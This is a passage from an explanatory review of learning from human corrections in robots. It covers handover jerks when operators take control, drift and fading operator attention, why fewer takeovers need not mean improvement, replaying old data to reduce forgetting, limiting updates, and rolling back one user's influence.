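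In each test attempt, an operator had the robot grip an object firmly, handed control to the policy, and then took control back three times. Ordinary takeovers often made the robot drop a tool or release a drill's trigger, while the new method kept the grip in nearly every attempt. With a bread clip, the new method reduced the sudden change in the hand's commands by 99.8 percent.

Two operators of unstated experience also used the system to pick up small parts. Over ten attempts, they had to retry one grasp with the new method and eight with ordinary control. Ordinary control was better for pressing the drill's trigger, though, succeeding ten times out of ten compared with eight for the new method.

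Other teams have tried similar remedies. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the first command after a takeover equals the robot's current hand position. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a display that shows the operator's pose beside the robot's before the takeover. After the takeover, the software blends from the robot's last hand command to the operator's over two seconds. In the finger example, the joint would be at 35 degrees after one second and at 10 degrees after two. Blending prevents a jerk, but the hand still loses its grip unless the operator matches the robot's pose before taking over.

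Handing control back carries a different risk, because the policy has to continue from wherever the person left the robot. In Wang and colleagues' kitchen test of steering, a nudge often put the arm in a position its policy couldn't handle. Li and colleagues measured the switch to the person, but not the return to the policy. A simple test would be to take control and hand it back without correcting anything. If the robot then fails more often than usual, the handover is causing the extra failures.

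The timing of a takeover also affects what the robot learns. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) presents a system that shows the operator the robot's upcoming motion so they can step in before an error. Policies trained on these early corrections made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on corrections given after an error.

### How small biases add up

Drift can start with the choice of training data, because people correct whatever went wrong most recently. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, half of each training batch comes from the latest session of corrections, a quarter from all the earlier sessions and a quarter from the original demonstrations. By the twelfth session, each of the eleven earlier sessions supplies only about 2.3 percent of the batch. If the owner spent the latest session on corrections involving a red laptop, those corrections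 dominate the update.

Pathak and Krishna found that training on the same sessions in a shuffled order left the final policy further from their target than training in the original order. The extra distance was 44 percent of the difference that random variation in training alone causes. This effect is small, and the experiment involved no real people or physical robot.

A second cause of drift is a change in how much feedback people give. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, in all four versions of the experiment, people who trained a program with TAMER gave more feedback at first and then much less. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that such a decline could mean that people are tired or have less to comment on as the learner improves.

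People may also watch a robot less closely as they come to trust it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) argues that they do, but only as an assumption. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) fits a model in which people take over from the robot less often as their trust rises. The robot always succeeded in that paper's experiments, so the experiments can't show whether people who trust a robot miss real faults.

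The available evidence from physical robots doesn't show attention fading. Wang and colleagues found that people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. Korkmaz and Bıyık report a takeover rate of about 30 to 40 percent throughout their user study, although they retrained the robot along the way. Both studies were short, so they are weak evidence about owners who have supervised a robot for months.

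Less feedback isn't necessarily worse. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) found no single best frequency for robot-arm tasks and suggests changing the frequency as the robot becomes more skilled. Inaccurate feedback may do more harm than infrequent feedback. In simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), advice that was right 95 percent of the time worked almost as well as perfect advice, but advice that was right 80 percent of the time was about as useful as none.

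People's standards can change too. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants stepped in earlier when the robot was usually right. When its path was direct or made its goal obvious, they corrected the good robot with 14 to 16 percent of the path still to go and the poor robot with 4 to 5 percent. Similarly, in the virtual dog experiment, people's ratings of the same step depended on the dog's record. However, both studies compared different groups of people and did not track how one person's standards changed as a robot improved.

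If standards do rise over time, old data will contradict new corrections. Suppose the coffee arm passes 5 centimetres from the laptop in its first week and the owner does not correct it. A method that counts uncorrected steps as good will store this as a correct example. If the owner wants 20 centimetres a month later, the software has to reconcile the new corrections with the stored example.

When several people correct the same robot, one person's habits can end up in another's recorded corrections. This happens with partial corrections, in which the software records a blend of the robot's action and the person's. The blend is calculated as in BlenDAgger, except that α is now the person's share. Suppose one owner has taught the arm to swing 10 centimetres to the left, and another wants it to go straight. If the second owner nudges the arm with α at 0.3, the software records a swing of 7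 centimetres to the left as that owner's correction. Pathak and Krishna measured this effect in simulation, but not with real users.

### Why fewer takeovers don't prove improvement

Researchers often measure progress by how rarely people take over from the robot. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) reports that takeovers became less frequent and shorter as its robot learned, and interprets this as a sign of growing trust. But takeovers would also become less frequent and shorter if people trusted the robot more than it deserved.

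The number of takeovers depends on how many faults occur and on how many the person notices. Suppose an owner watches 100 coffee deliveries in each of three situations, with at most one fault per delivery:

| | First month | Later: the owner notices less | Later: the robot is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries with a fault | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Share of faults the owner notices | 80% | 40% | 80% |
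| Takeovers | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Faults left uncorrected | 10 | 30 | 5 |

Takeovers fall by half in both of the later situations. In one, the robot has improved. In the other, it makes as many mistakes as before, but three times as many go uncorrected. Methods that count uncorrected steps as good would then train on those 30 uncorrected faulty deliveries.

Takeover figures can also miss some faults. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, so they may take over less often from a robot that moves steadily towards the wrong result than from one that hesitates.

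*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the average share of time during which an intervention is active, including times when the robot stops or asks for help, and pairs it with the success rate. Using both measures is better than using the intervention rate alone, but only if someone other than the inattentive owner judges success. The owner in the middle column of the table would report no failures, because they corrected every fault they noticed.

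Even when researchers know the true outcomes, they can't easily tell how reliably silence indicates approval. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 percent of the attempts people left alone were failures with the good robot, compared with 4.1 percent with the poor one, and conclude that silence is less reliable as approval when a robot is good. But their rates of missed and unnecessary corrections imply that failures made up about 1 percent of these attempts for the good robot and 26 percent for the poor one. If those rates are right, silence is a much less reliable sign of approval when a robot often fails.

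One way to measure the owner's attention is to plant harmless faults, such as putting the cup down on the wrong coaster. If the owner notices four out of ten planted faults, 20 takeovers suggest about 50 faults. Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate, but they would reveal a large drop in attention.

### Keeping old data

Mixing old examples into each update is the best-supported remedy for forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* compares this with training only on new data and with penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The table shows the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points. A negative number means the robot got better at them.

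| Model and task set | New data only | With the penalty | With old examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 70 | 61 | −1 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 56 | 54 | −7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 75 | 77 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 76 | 73 | 8 |

The software kept about 20 percent of the data from each earlier task. When it kept only 2 percent, vision-language-action models (VLAs) lost roughly 10 to 20 points, and smaller policies without pretraining lost 40 to 50. A few steps of further training could restore skills that a VLA seemed to have lost. If the original data are no longer available, the robot can record its own successful behaviour before an update and train on the recordings. This also reduced forgetting in the study of self-demonstrated control.

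It is less clear whether mixing old and new data preserves a model's general knowledge. *Actions as Language* (2025) calls mixing the most common effective strategy, but warns that finding the right proportion takes many training runs and tests on real robots. In *TwinBrainVLA*, training on an equal mix of robot recordings and questions about images did not prevent the loss of visual understanding.

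Old corrections can also preserve an unwanted preference. Pathak and Krishna had one simulated user teach the robot to prefer a gap that all the other users disliked, then removed that user and let the others continue correcting the robot. The preference shrank to 15 percent of its original strength and stayed there, because the software kept training on the removed user's corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections, the preference shrank to 2 percent.

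### Testing updates and limiting them

A robot could keep a list of past cases and accept an update only if the updated policy still handles them, as programmers do with regression tests. The VLA studies discovered forgetting by retesting, but they used the retests only to measure it and did not reject updates that caused it. Van Waveren and colleagues' idea of trying each new rule in several kitchens has a similar purpose.

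Checking whether an update has made a robot worse at old tasks is difficult because it takes many tests. Suppose a robot used to succeed at an old task 90 percent of the time, and the owner accepts an update if the robot succeeds in at least nine of ten attempts. A policy that has dropped to 70 percent would pass 15 percent of the time, while one still at 90 percent would fail 26 percent of the time. With 20 old tasks, even this unreliable test would take 200 attempts per update. That is feasible in a simulator, but few owners would do it at home.

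Another option is to limit how far each update can move the policy:

loss = −log π_new(a_h | s) + λ × KL(π_new, π_old)

The first term is the usual one for copying a person's action. KL measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, and λ sets how strongly the loss limits that difference. If the coffee arm takes the detour 10 percent of the time and the owner corrects it towards the detour, the loss with λ at 1 is lowest when the arm takes the detour about 48 percent of the time. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the arm takes the detour almost always. A strong limit therefore preserves old behaviour but can leave the fault only partly corrected.

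*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a pretrained policy without such a limit made some initial progress and then collapsed. It also reports that training only a small set of added parameters reduces forgetting in VLAs. *RL's Razor* (2025) links forgetting to how far training moves a model. But not all limits work equally well; the parameter penalty in the table above made almost no difference.

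Yang and colleagues instead limit how much each recorded action can influence an update. Their method, ALOE, gives more weight to actions with a higher estimated advantage, but caps that weight. ALOE had the highest success rate on all four real tasks. One of the methods it beat updates its policy in the same way, so this result isn't evidence for the cap.

### Restoring an earlier version

If an update goes wrong, the simplest repair is to load a copy of the policy saved before the update, but this also discards every good correction made since. Pathak and Krishna tested a more selective method: start from the copy saved just before a particular user's first session, then repeat all the later training without that user.

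Rerunning the whole simulation without the user produced a robot to compare with the repaired one. When users took over completely, the repaired policy was as close to this robot's policy as random variation in training allows. Deleting the user's data and retraining on everything else at once did not work as well, because it lost the order of the sessions. The software therefore has to save the order and random seeds of its updates as well as the corrections.

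With partial corrections, none of the tested methods fully removed a user's influence for values of α from 0.2 to 0.6. In the earlier example, the second owner's data would still contain the 7-centimetre swing after the software had deleted everything the first owner did. Shared control improved novices' corrections in BlenDAgger, but it may also make a bad teacher's influence harder to undo.

The owner also has to know whose corrections to remove. When one of three simulated users was clearly harmful, retraining without each user in turn identified the harmful one in 85 to 95 percent of runs. With six users who simply had different preferences, this method ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did. Keeping a full record also creates a privacy problem. The log and every policy saved after a person's first session still contain what that person taught the robot,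 so the operator has to delete those too if the person asks for their data to be removed.
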